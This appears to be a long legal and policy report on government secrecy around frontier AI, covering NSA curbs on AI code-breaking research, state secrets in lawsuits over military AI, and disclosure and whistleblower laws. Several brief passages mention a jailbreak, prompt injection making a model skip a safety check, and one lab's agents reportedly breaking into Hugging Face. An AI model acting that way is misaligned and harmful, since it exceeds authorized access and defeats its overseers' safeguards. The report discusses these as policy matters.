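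A lab that refused the request would break no known law. But labs have reasons to stay on good terms with the government, which effectively shut down two of Anthropic's models in June. The NSA also helps decide which unreleased models need government review. Officials also describe cooperation as an existing commitment. According to Caputo and colleagues, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton wrote on December 5 that the companies had promised in a "historic White House Accord" to act responsibly. Altman's remarks suggest that OpenAI may simply agree with the government on this subject.

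### Which laws could support the NSA's proposals?

The NSA is considering something stricter than a pause. According to the sources in Geo News, it has shown AI companies draft rules that would:

1. require government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry
2. give the NSA a first look at any significant findings from AI code-breaking
3. limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms with AI.

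Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements, how the government would impose them, or which agency would enforce them. No single existing law would support all three.

The NSA could most easily introduce clearances through a contract. It could pay a lab for code-breaking research, sponsor the lab for a facility clearance and classify the results. The results would pass the ownership test because the government had commissioned them. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work if it were classified. That could happen under such a contract, since only American citizens can hold clearances. However, a lab could turn the contract down, and the clearance rules do not cover mathematics that a company does for itself with its own money.

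Export law could impose some of this secrecy without the lab's consent. The Commerce Control List has an entry, 5A004, for products designed to break encryption, and related entries for the software and technology behind them. If a lab built a specialized code-breaking tool, the Commerce Department could require a license before foreign employees saw the tool's unpublished source code or design. That would keep some foreigners out, but it would not require American researchers to get clearances. A general-purpose model also probably would not count as "designed" to break encryption just because it is good at mathematics.

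A first look has a somewhat better basis in existing law. Federal contractors must already protect information they originate and send it to the responsible agency, but only if they believe it needs classification. All three labs have held defense agreements. The Defense Production Act may be more useful, because it lets the president demand information from companies about matters important to national defense. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report safety tests of their most powerful models, but President Trump revoked that order in 2025. No court settled whether the Act reaches that far, and Congress has to renew most of it periodically.

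Seeing a finding first would not let the NSA suppress it. The criminal law on disclosing cryptographic secrets covers only classified information, and officials cannot ordinarily classify a private lab's discovery. An order against publication would face the same constitutional problem the Office of Legal Counsel identified in 1978. The government could argue harm more strongly than it could then, because so much of the economy now depends on encryption. But it still lacks a specific statute like the one behind the preliminary injunction in the *Progressive* case.

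The limits on commercial users need the least legal support, because the labs are already imposing their own. If a lab refused, the Commerce Department could try to restrict its foreign users with an is-informed letter, but it is unclear whether typing a prompt counts as an export. No comparable power covers American users. These limits on use would also make it harder for honest engineers to test their own systems, and attackers could switch to an open-weight model that no American company controls.

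According to Geo News, an NSA clearance requirement for code-breaking research would be the strictest American limit on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of many encryption programs.

### The case for holding findings back

When researchers find a flaw in a program, the maker can often fix it within days. A weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method takes much longer to fix, because everyone who uses the method has to replace it. Even OpenAI and Anthropic, which know what they found, expect their own move to new encryption to last into the first half of 2027. Publishing an attack before then would help criminals and foreign spies more than it would help defenders, who already know what to do.

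Some data will remain at risk after the upgrade because new encryption cannot protect copies that adversaries have already taken. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces an NSA warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. This is a good reason to keep some methods secret for longer than the migration takes.

These points support withholding results, but a halt to research needs a further argument. Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the labs' work, according to VandeHei, and China can't steal an attack that a lab hasn't developed. The labs are responsible for their own security, and if officials don't trust it, a pause is a reasonable short-term precaution while the labs improve it.

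### The case against slowing research

Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for work on the foundations of cryptography. She argues that people can trust an encryption method only after many experts have tried hard to break it, and that AI is a powerful new way to try. She also doubts that a few labs or one country can contain a mathematical discovery. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in cryptography, but most cryptographers have long shared her view of open testing.

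The timing strengthens her case. The world is about to move its most important systems to post-quantum methods, and finding a flaw in those methods now would be far less disruptive than finding it after everyone has adopted them. In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green made a similar point, writing that there could not be a better time for AI to become good at code-breaking (quoted in Willison, 2026). Green was discussing public research, but secret tests could also reveal that a new standard was unsafe, and a complete pause would prevent both.

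Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway. He called the proposals nationalization, although the government wouldn't own the labs or their findings. He is partly right about foreign competition. A source told Reuters that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. A long pause is therefore risky, because American defenders could lose their head start. But a few months of secrecy could still be valuable if banks and hospitals used the time to upgrade their systems.

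On balance, the labs should withhold dangerous results for now but keep testing the new standards under tight security. The NSA's request for a small, coordinated team could allow this, depending on who may join. A team limited to cleared Americans would exclude many of the best cryptographers, including some who made the discoveries. Giving a few trusted outsiders temporary access, with a fixed date for reviewing what they may publish, would protect the findings while losing less of that expertise.

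The NSA is also an awkward choice to decide when the secrecy ends, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. Because it sees every discovery first, it could exploit a weakness before telling anyone to fix it. Soghoian points out that the government's existing process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws favors secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. He wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to take part in such decisions. In this case the NSA issued its public warning sooner than the companies had expected, which suggests it put defense first. But it has not committed to doing so again, and neither it nor the labs have set a date for publishing the findings.

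## State secrets and lawsuits over harm from military AI

Secrecy can also determine the outcome when someone harmed by a model sues. The government can invoke the state secrets privilege, its right to keep evidence out of court when disclosure would endanger national security. A related rule, the Totten bar, requires courts to dismiss some lawsuits over secret contracts before considering the evidence. A developer cannot waive the privilege, but will often benefit from it when sued.

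### The *Reynolds* privilege

In October 1948 an Air Force bomber caught fire and crashed in Georgia during a test of secret electronic equipment. The widows of three civilians on board sued the government and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused to show the report even to the judge, who therefore treated negligence as proved and awarded damages. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) reversed that judgment and set rules that courts still follow:

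1. The head of the department that controls the information must make a formal claim after personally considering the matter.
2. The judge decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military secrets. The judge may accept the claim without reading the documents.
3. The more the other side needs the evidence, the harder the judge should examine the claim. But no need is great enough to overcome the privilege once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake.

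The justices considered the widows' need weak because the Air Force had offered to let the surviving crew members testify about anything unclassified.

If a judge rejects the privilege claim, the ordinary rules of evidence apply. If the judge accepts it, the evidence is excluded and the case continues without it. But courts have dismissed cases when the plaintiff could no longer prove their case, the defendant could no longer present a valid defense, or any trial would risk revealing the secret.

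An heir of one of the crash victims read the declassified accident records in 2000. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the records mentioned secret equipment without giving details and otherwise described the negligence that caused the crash. The constitutional scholar Louis Fisher writes that newspapers had reported the secret equipment the day after the accident.

The families went back to court and accused the Air Force of lying. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, government lawyers replied that papers that seem trivial today could have been sensitive 50 years earlier. In *Herring v. US* (2005), the Third Circuit held that the families had not shown perjury, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

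The government's point about hindsight is fair, but it doesn't explain why a judge could not have read the report in private and released the passages about negligence. A report on a military AI accident would raise the same problem, because it might describe a secret mission in one section and an ordinary software fault in another.

### The Totten bar and secret contracts

The *Totten* bar comes from an 1875 case about a Civil War spy whose estate sued for wages that it said President Lincoln had promised him. The Supreme Court threw out the suit because the contract itself was secret. The bar ends a case before a judge considers, as under *Reynolds*, whether it can proceed without the secret evidence.

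The bar applies most clearly to people who made a secret agreement with the government, so it is a bigger threat to a lab seeking payment for covert work than to an injured third party. It is also hard to apply where the government has announced the contract, as it did with the eight companies that agreed in May 2026 to supply AI for classified networks.

But a public contract can lead to a dispute that neither side can win in court. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Navy had canceled a stealth aircraft, the A-12, and accused its two builders of default. The companies answered that the government had withheld knowledge about stealth that they needed. A trial court once ordered the government to pay them $1.2 billion, according to Courthouse News, but later rulings favored the government. The U.S. Supreme Court held that secrecy prevented a court from testing the companies'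 defense. It left both sides where they had stood on the day they filed suit, so neither could recover money from the other. A lab with a classified contract would therefore be wise to get paid as the work proceeds, because it might not be able to sue for the balance.

### Torture and surveillance cases

Outsiders have also lost cases against contractors. In 2007 the American Civil Liberties Union sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, on behalf of five men who said it had helped the CIA fly prisoners overseas to be tortured. The trial judge dismissed the suit, saying that "no protective procedure can salvage this case", according to ABA Journal's *Judge Dismisses Renditions Case, Cites State Secrets Concerns*. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2010 by six votes to five, even though much of the program was already public.

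The Supreme Court decided two more cases in March 2022. In one, *FBI v. Fazaga*, Muslims in Southern California alleged that the FBI had spied on them because of their religion. A statute lets judges privately review whether certain surveillance was lawful, and the plaintiffs argued that this procedure replaced the state secrets privilege. The Court unanimously disagreed, but did not decide whether the case had to be dismissed. People who sue over AI-assisted surveillance will therefore face the privilege too.

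In *United States v. Zubaydah*, a Guantánamo prisoner wanted two former CIA contractors to testify about a secret prison in Poland. Journalists and a European court had already described the prison, but the Supreme Court still upheld the state secrets privilege because confirmation by the contractors would be much like confirmation by the CIA. By the same reasoning, victims of a military strike might not be able to make a developer confirm that its model was used, even if a newspaper had already reported it.

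### Defenses that need no secrets

A military contractor can also argue that it is not liable even if everything the plaintiff alleges is true. The main defense for equipment makers comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), in which the family of a drowned Marine pilot sued over a helicopter's escape hatch. The hatch opened outward, as the government had required. A maker can avoid liability under state law for a design defect if:

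- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment met them
- the maker warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

This defense ordinarily does not cover a stock product that the government buys as is. It also does not cover a feature that the government did not specify. In the justices' example, a government contract for an air conditioner specifies only the amount of cooling, so the maker can still be liable for leaving out a safety feature. AI contracts often resemble this one, because officials can specify the tasks a model should perform but not the weights that determine how it performs them.

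Contractors have also relied on the immunity that Congress kept for the government against claims arising from the military's wartime "combatant activities". The statute does not mention contractors, but several appeals courts have extended the immunity to them. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit dismissed a suit against the government and the makers of an American warship's air-defense system. The suit was brought by families of passengers on an Iranian airliner that the ship had shot down after mistaking it for a hostile aircraft.

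The U.S. Supreme Court weakened this protection on April 22, 2026, in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. In 2016, a Taliban operative who worked for a contractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan built a bomb there and killed five people. Winston Hencely, a soldier who confronted him and was permanently injured, sued the contractor, Fluor, for poor supervision. An Army investigation had already found Fluor primarily responsible. The justices ruled six to three that the suit could go ahead, because the military had neither ordered nor authorized the conduct Hencely was suing over. Justice Thomas wrote that contractors don't share the government's immunity merely because they work for it in a war zone.

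Justice Alito warned in dissent that Fluor would try to blame the military, demand sensitive documents and question commanders under oath. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* notes that the decision displaced the tests other appeals courts had used. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reports that contractors are likely to reconsider their prices and the risks they accept.

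*Hencely* may make the state secrets privilege more important for AI developers. Cases that judges used to dismiss early can now reach discovery, when the two sides demand each other's documents and the government is most likely to step in.

### A convoy of water trucks

Suppose the military runs a commercial model on a Secret network to sort drone images. The model labels a convoy of water trucks as rocket launchers, an officer approves a strike, and nine civilians die. Their families cannot realistically sue the government, which has kept its immunity from claims over wartime combat and injuries in foreign countries. They instead sue the developer in California, where it has its headquarters, for negligent design and failure to warn.

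The closest real case is *White v. Raytheon Company* (Stearns, 2008). In April 2003 an American Patriot missile shot down Lieutenant Nathan White's Navy jet over Iraq. His widow sued Raytheon, the maker, alleging that the Patriot system often mistook friendly aircraft for enemy missiles and that the company knew it.

The developer would probably begin by arguing that courts may not review a military decision. A court rejected this argument from Raytheon, even though the Army had chosen to deploy the Patriot. The families should therefore challenge the developer's design and warnings rather than the officer's decision to fire.

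The developer would next raise the contractor defense from *Boyle*. If the military used the same model as the public, the developer will struggle to show that officials approved a precise design. Its position improves if the Pentagon ordered a tuned version, knew how often the model confused trucks with launchers, and approved it anyway. The developer would also cite *Koohi*. The families would answer that, after *Hencely*, a contractor is protected only for what the military ordered or authorized, and nobody ordered a model that could not recognize a water truck. The families have the better argument if the flaw was hidden, but a weaker one if officials knew the error rate and accepted it. *Koohi* also remains a danger to their case in California because it concerned weapons makers and a mistaken target, while *Hencely* concerned the supervision of an employee.

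If the case survives, each side asks for documents. In *White*, the judge then paused the exchange so that the government could decide whether to intervene, and three months later the Secretary of the Army claimed the privilege. He covered the Patriot's technical design and weaknesses, including its identification software, and the rules for when its crew could fire. In the truck case, the Secretary of Defense could make a similar claim over most of the useful evidence:

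| Evidence | What it could reveal about the strike | Would the privilege cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| The drone images and the prompts | Whether the trucks were hard to recognize | Almost certainly, because they show what the drone's sensors can see |
| The model's answers and logs | Whether it was confidently wrong, or whether staff ignored its doubts | Probably |
| The military's tests before deployment | How often it had made this mistake | Almost certainly |
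| The developer's warnings to the Pentagon | Whether officials accepted a known risk | Probably in part |
| The developer's tests of its public model | Whether it knew of the flaw | Probably not, unless they expose a weakness in the military system |

The developer may not have the first three kinds of evidence, because a lab often cannot see what users type on a classified network. The families would then have to seek that evidence from the Pentagon.

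Without this material, the case could fail in two ways. The families might be unable to prove their claim, as happened in a suit over a missile-defense system that allegedly failed to protect a Navy frigate. Judge Winter of the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal in 1991. Or the families might have enough public evidence and still lose. In *White*, Judge Richard Stearns accepted that the widow could make out a basic case from public information, but he dismissed it because Raytheon could not defend itself fairly without secrets. Raytheon wanted to show that the Army had known and accepted the Patriot's limits, and that the crew could have prevented the accident by following procedure.

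This outcome benefits a developer that has a secret defense, whether or not the defense would have worked. As Stearns noted, the D.C. Circuit allows dismissal on this ground only after a judge privately reviews the secret record and finds that the defense is valid and that a jury would probably reach the wrong result without it. Stearns wrote in his opinion that he had read a classified statement by the Army Secretary, but he did not mention reading the test results or specifications. The families should insist that the judge read the model's actual logs and test results.

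### Proving the flaw in public

The families have an advantage over Akiko White because they can test the public model, while she could not buy a Patriot to test. Suppose their expert shows the model 1,000 commercial satellite images of water trucks, and it labels 80 of them as rocket launchers, nearly all in images taken when the sun was low. That would be good evidence of a flaw in the public model. The developer's test results and customer complaints might show that the developer had known about the problem, and a court could order it to produce them under ordinary confidentiality rules.

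Connecting this flaw to the strike is much harder. The families would need to show that the military used the same version, that tuning had not removed the flaw, and that the officer relied on the model's answer. The government might claim that even the version number is secret. It could also object to the families using the experiment in court, because a list of conditions in which the model fails would help an enemy hide a launcher. Courts have accepted that harmless-looking facts can reveal a secret when combined.

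Public evidence could therefore prove that the flaw exists and perhaps that the developer was careless, but probably not that the flaw killed anyone. The families' best hope would be for the Pentagon to release an official investigation, like the Army's report on Bagram that helped Hencely.

### Suits so far

No reported suit appears to involve civilians harmed by a frontier model in military use. The lack of suits is weak evidence that no such harm has occurred, since survivors of a strike may never learn that a model was used to help choose the target. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, lists the Patriot accident and reproduces Reuters' *Woman Sues Raytheon Over Iraq Friendly Fire Death* (2007), but the Patriot's identification software long predates today's models.

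The privilege ended a recent lawsuit over military software, but only after years of litigation. In 2016 Geospatial Technology Associates sued the government for infringing its patent and copyright in NINJA.pro, which Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege* describes as "object-based identification software". The company said the Army, the Air Force and an intelligence agency had used the program. In January 2021 the court gave the government 59 more days to decide whether to claim the privilege, according to the U.S. Court of Federal Claims' *Geospatial Technology Associates, LLC v. The United States* (2021). Crowell & Moring's *Contractor's Copyright Infringement Claims* (2024) reports that a judge found the dispute fit for trial in May 2024.

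The case never went to trial. Morgan Lewis' *From Critical Materials to Bid Protests* (2026) describes what is almost certainly the same case without naming it. The judge spent several years trying to exclude the secrets and let the rest of the suit proceed, then dismissed it because the government could not properly defend itself without the secrets. The government, as defendant, had made the secrecy claim that led to the dismissal.

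Other disputes over AI and national security have not depended on the state secrets privilege. Anthropic's suits against the Pentagon concerned its exclusion from military work. *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Justice Department, in a pollution suit over AI data centers in Mississippi, argued that national security required the centers. Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership's Records* (2026) announced a suit for records of how senior military officials use generative AI. Such suits can uncover policies and perhaps errors, but they don't compensate people who have been harmed.

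### Proposals for reform

Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed a State Secrets Protection Act, most prominently in 2008 and 2009. It would have required judges to read the disputed evidence instead of relying on an official's description, and to order an unclassified substitute where possible. Federal courts already use such substitutes in criminal trials, where the government may have to drop its case if it withholds evidence the defendant needs.

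The Bush administration opposed the 2008 bill, arguing that the Constitution leaves judgments about national security harm to the executive branch and that judges are poorly placed to make them. In *General Dynamics*, the Justice Department also argued that a ruling for the government would not lead to abuse of the privilege. In 2009 the department adopted its own limits. It required the attorney general's approval and a risk of significant harm, and barred claims meant to hide lawbreaking or embarrassment. But the department can change the policy, and plaintiffs cannot enforce it. The *Reynolds* accident report is a strong argument for making judges examine the evidence themselves, and Justice Gorsuch used it in his *Zubaydah* dissent.

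A judge who reads all the evidence may still find that a fair public trial is impossible, so better review would not help every victim. Congress could instead move claims from the developer to the government. It has done this for contractors in the nuclear weapons testing program, as Justice Thomas noted in *Hencely*. That change alone would leave the truck drivers' families with nothing, because the government would still be immune. They would need a compensation fund that pays for proven civilian harm without a finding of fault and has investigators with security clearances who can read the logs. The military can already make condolence payments, but these are voluntary and do not require anyone to find out why the model was wrong.

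## Effects on a developer's commercial products and safety research

Even if a lab limits its military work to a few contracts, secrecy can affect its other products and its safety research. The same researchers, weights and computers often serve both military and ordinary customers, and the government that buys a lab's models also has a say in when the lab releases new ones. Secrecy can spread through staff knowledge, shared models, findings that staff cannot publish, fear of losing the government's favor, and security controls that are cheaper to apply to everyone.

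### What cleared staff cannot tell their colleagues

Suppose a cleared safety researcher finds that a model on a Secret network ignores its safeguards when it reads very long intelligence reports. The next day she returns to the team that tests the public version, which probably has the same weakness. Her nondisclosure agreement bars her from describing what she saw. She could suggest testing long documents, but her colleagues would ask why, and a careful person might avoid the subject. The team would then find the flaw later or not at all.

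IBM's researchers were in a similar position in the 1970s, when they designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which banks used for decades. By 1974 they had discovered differential cryptanalysis, a way to attack a cipher by studying how small changes to a message alter the encrypted result, and they built DES to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept both the technique and the reasons for DES's design secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two cryptographers in Israel, rediscovered the method and published it around 1990. Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, confirmed in 1994 that the company had already known about it.

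IBM's customers got a stronger cipher, but designers elsewhere did not know what to guard against. In 1987 the Japanese company NTT published FEAL, a cipher that proved very weak against this kind of attack. IBM also could not explain its own cipher's design to critics who suspected that the NSA had planted a hidden weakness in it.

The DES case is good evidence that researchers at a commercial company will keep an important discovery secret for many years at an agency's request, and that this secrecy can harm other companies' products. No similar case at an AI lab is public, but cleared staff could not lawfully describe one.

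### Faults in shared weights

A government version of a model usually starts from the same weights as the public one, so a fault in those weights probably affects both. The lab can freely tell the military about faults it finds in the public version, but the military may be unable to report faults to the lab, because a description could reveal what its staff were doing with the model. Anthropic could not see directly how the military used Claude Gov. OpenAI's safety researchers with security clearances may see more, but they still need permission to tell the team that maintains ChatGPT what they find.

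Delays can also leave the military with a worse model than the public has. On the classified networks where Claude runs, the Pentagon can fix a model only by installing a newly trained one, so a fault that the lab has already repaired for the public may remain there for months.

The June export order followed a jailbreak of Fable 5 alone but also covered Mythos 5. This suggests that trouble with one version can interrupt another, though officials may have had other reasons to include Mythos. It is plausible on technical grounds that a fault the military already knew about could harm a lab's ordinary customers, but no public evidence shows that this has happened.

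### Findings that stay unpublished

The best-documented effect of secrecy is that findings go unpublished. These include results from Anthropic's tests of nuclear risks from its models, labs' recent methods for attacking cryptography, and the model assessments that the Trump administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing. Other labs cannot check such results or test their own models in the same way, and studies of patent secrecy suggest that secret work leads to less follow-on research.

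Labs also stay quiet for reasons other than government secrecy. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that no broad American law requires developers to tell the public about dangerous behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm. A lab can therefore withhold an embarrassing test result without the NSA's involvement. Attributing a missing paper to government secrecy requires knowing that the lab would otherwise have published it. The cryptography case comes closest to meeting that test, because Anthropic had published similar work in July 2026.

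### Fear of losing contracts or approval

A lab that needs officials' goodwill has a reason to avoid research that would embarrass them. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, which a federal judge in California found to be unlawful retaliation for public criticism, made this a realistic worry.

This is strong evidence that labs face pressure, but much weaker evidence that the pressure changes what they study. Anthropic sued the government and published its July cryptography results just weeks after the export order. It reportedly stopped that research only after the NSA asked. A specific request from an agency therefore seems to have had more effect than a general fear of punishment, at least on a company with a large commercial business. A small lab that depended on defense contracts might behave differently, and outsiders would not know about the papers it decided not to write.

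### Controls that spread to the whole company

Companies often apply a rule to everyone because sorting people or data would take too much work. After the June order, for example, Anthropic shut out American users as well as foreign ones because it could not quickly tell them apart.

A lab that signs a contract has more time to plan. The evidence on contracts is mostly predictions, such as a healthcare company's warning to the Pentagon that it would have to build a separate network. If a contract required detailed logs and American staff for any system that held a military model, a lab that trained all its models with the same code and computing clusters might extend those terms to its whole research team.

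Better protection for model weights would benefit a developer's commercial products too, because it makes theft harder whoever the customer is. But visiting academics and outside safety testers would probably lose access first, since they bring in no revenue and each of them needs separate checks. OpenAI and Google have put their government business in separate companies, so labs do sometimes find separation worth the expense, although a base model that every team uses is harder to separate than contracts and sales staff.

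### What security work gives back

Supporters of closer ties with the security agencies argue that developers get something valuable in return for these drawbacks. Their argument about money is not very convincing for the largest labs. The Pentagon's 2025 awards were tiny compared with what Anthropic later raised on the stock market, and nobody has published how much of the award money went to safety research. Government money could matter far more to a small company or a university AI safety group.

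Access to government information is a better reason for a developer to accept secrecy. Anthropic could hardly have built its classifier for nuclear weapons questions without the government's knowledge of what would help a bomb-maker. Intelligence agencies may also know which foreign groups are trying to steal a lab's weights, and President Trump's June memorandum offered to share such warnings.

Secrecy also keeps some findings from people who would misuse them. If a lab found that a series of prompts made its model explain how to produce a dangerous virus, publishing the prompts before fixing the model would be reckless.

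These benefits are greatest for nuclear, biological and intelligence matters, where the government has knowledge that labs lack or where attackers could use a result immediately. They are much smaller for ordinary faults, such as a model skipping a safety check because of instructions hidden in a document. Public researchers understand such faults at least as well as the government does and can build better defenses if they know about them. A good contract would therefore require the agency to send the lab an unclassified description, without mission details, of any fault that also affects the public model.

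### University labs and Project Maven

Universities faced a similar choice during the Vietnam War. In April 1969, Stanford students occupied a laboratory that did classified electronics research, and the university ended the laboratory's classified work. In 1970 Stanford separated from the Stanford Research Institute, a large military contractor. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), protesters objected to the Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed guidance systems for the Apollo spacecraft and for nuclear missiles. MIT announced in 1970 that it would give up the laboratory, which became the independent Charles Stark Draper Laboratory in 1973.

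The separations mostly achieved what the universities wanted. Their campuses became more open, and the military kept its suppliers because both separated institutions continued their defense work. MIT also kept Lincoln Laboratory, which does classified research away from the main campus. The protests therefore moved the research more than they reduced it. But the universities lost their say over the work they had given up.

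An AI lab could copy this arrangement only in part. MIT's missile guidance laboratory had its own staff, buildings and products, and the university's other departments did not depend on its designs. A military AI company that split off from a lab would still need the lab's next base model, and the two would have to keep exchanging information about the model's faults.

Google instead withdrew from a military project. In 2017 it began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Several thousand employees signed a protest letter in 2018, and about a dozen reportedly resigned. That June Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, including Palantir. Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025, and in May 2026 it was one of the eight companies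 that agreed to supply AI for classified networks.

Maven shows that a company could leave military AI work without obvious punishment in 2018, but that its refusal might not last. Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that leaving has become riskier. Google's employees could protest only because they had found out about the project, and far fewer people would know enough about a classified contract to object.

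### California and New York

Several laws instead require labs to disclose information. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a report with each new model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

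| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| National security redactions in published documents | Allowed | Allowed |
| Lawful federal activity as a "catastrophic risk" | Excluded | Excluded |
| Conflict with a federal contract | The contract prevails | No such exception on the law's list |

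California's last exception, which could matter most, is that SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. An agency and a lab could therefore agree to a clause that forbids the lab from reporting certain incidents to the state. The exception does not seem to cover a lab that supplies a model through Palantir and has no federal contract of its own. New York's exceptions, in the text published by the New York State Senate, cover only some academic research and two public research bodies. Federal secrecy law would still override New York's rules for classified details, but an ordinary contract clause about unclassified publications would be a much weaker excuse for not reporting.

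Both states require a lab to describe what it has redacted and why, as far as security allows, and to keep the full document for five years. They also forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose secret tests show that a public model can help design a nerve agent, but the lab's weaker public tests don't detect this. If the lab's managers know about both, a report based only on the public tests might break the law. But both laws excuse reasonable statements made in good faith, so a lab whose report-writers lack clearances and don't know about the secret tests may face less legal risk than one that keeps them informed.

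Even if developers complied fully, the public would learn little about incidents. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident under either law only if it leads to death or injury. The states also keep incident reports out of public records and will publish only anonymous yearly summaries.

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law on July 6, 2026. Its law goes further than the other two by requiring yearly outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), though these do not start until 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). An auditor without a security clearance could not examine a lab's classified work.

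Congress might replace much of this. The Great American AI Act, still a discussion draft, would copy many of the states' disclosure rules but suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but argues that the suspension would make it harmful overall.

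Merken and Scarcella note that stock market rules also require public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The attorney general can allow a delay if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

### European duties

A lab that sells its model in the European Union also has duties under the EU's AI Act. It must give regulators technical documentation on request and publish a summary of the training data. The strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must test them, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

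The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A special version for the Pentagon would normally be exempt, but a public model with the same base weights would still be covered. If a classified test exposed a serious fault in those weights, the lab would have to reduce the risk in Europe without revealing how it had learned of the fault. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models lets developers redact the reports they send to the AI Office where national security laws that apply to them require it.

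Neither the EU nor US states can make a lab hand over a classified finding. But the lab still has to test its public model, and it can often reproduce a classified fault with harmless data and report that result instead.

### Which whistleblowers the law protects

If a lab reports nothing, an employee might. Three federal laws protect people who work for government contractors, and the one that applies depends on the customer:

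| Law | Whose employees it protects | Where an employee can take a retaliation complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. 4701 | Defense Department and NASA contractors | The inspector general, then a federal court |
| 41 U.S.C. 4712 | Contractors of most other agencies | The inspector general, then a federal court |
| 50 U.S.C. 3234 | Intelligence agencies and their contractors | Procedures within the executive branch |

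The first two laws cover reports of serious waste, abuse of authority or lawbreaking connected with a federal contract, and reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". An employee can report to Congress, an inspector general, law enforcement, the officials who oversee the contract, or the company's own investigators, but not to a journalist. PolicyRisk's *Title 41, §4712* notes that the rights cannot be waived, so a lab cannot remove them through an employment contract.

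Employees of labs with federal contracts may therefore have more protection than many people assume. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who warned the government before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. That is right about private-sector workers in general, but the two contractor laws do not expressly require the danger to come from the contract. An employee of a defense contractor could therefore argue that they cover a warning about an unreleased commercial model. The lab would answer that Congress meant these laws to police federal contracts, and a court might agree.

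The largest gap in whistleblower protection is for intelligence work. Under the procurement rules in *3.900 Scope of subpart*, 41 U.S.C. 4712 does not protect an intelligence contractor's employee who discloses information that concerns an intelligence agency's activities or that the employee discovered while working for one. The defense law has the same exception. A researcher who reported a dangerous flaw she found while helping the Navy repair ships could take a retaliation claim to court, but she could not use either law if she found the flaw while working for the NSA, even though the NSA is part of the Defense Department.

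The employee would have to rely on the intelligence whistleblower law. Congress extended its protection to intelligence contractors in January 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2019). The law bars retaliation, such as demotion, for lawful reports to certain officials, inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees. But the employee cannot ordinarily sue, so her protection depends on the same part of government she may have criticized. The law's definition of an intelligence agency also excludes the FBI, as LegalFix's *§ 3234. Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community* shows.

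A separate procedure lets a whistleblower take an "urgent concern" to Congress through an inspector general. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower* (2022) describes a change that gave inspectors general the final say over what counts as urgent, so the head of the agency can no longer argue that a concern does not qualify.

None of these laws lets her give classified information to anyone not authorized to receive it, which rules out reporters, most outside safety experts and state officials without clearances. In September 2026, New York's attorney general urged AI workers to report unsafe practices through a secure portal, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). A researcher could use the portal to describe a fault in the public model, but not to describe what she saw on a Secret network.

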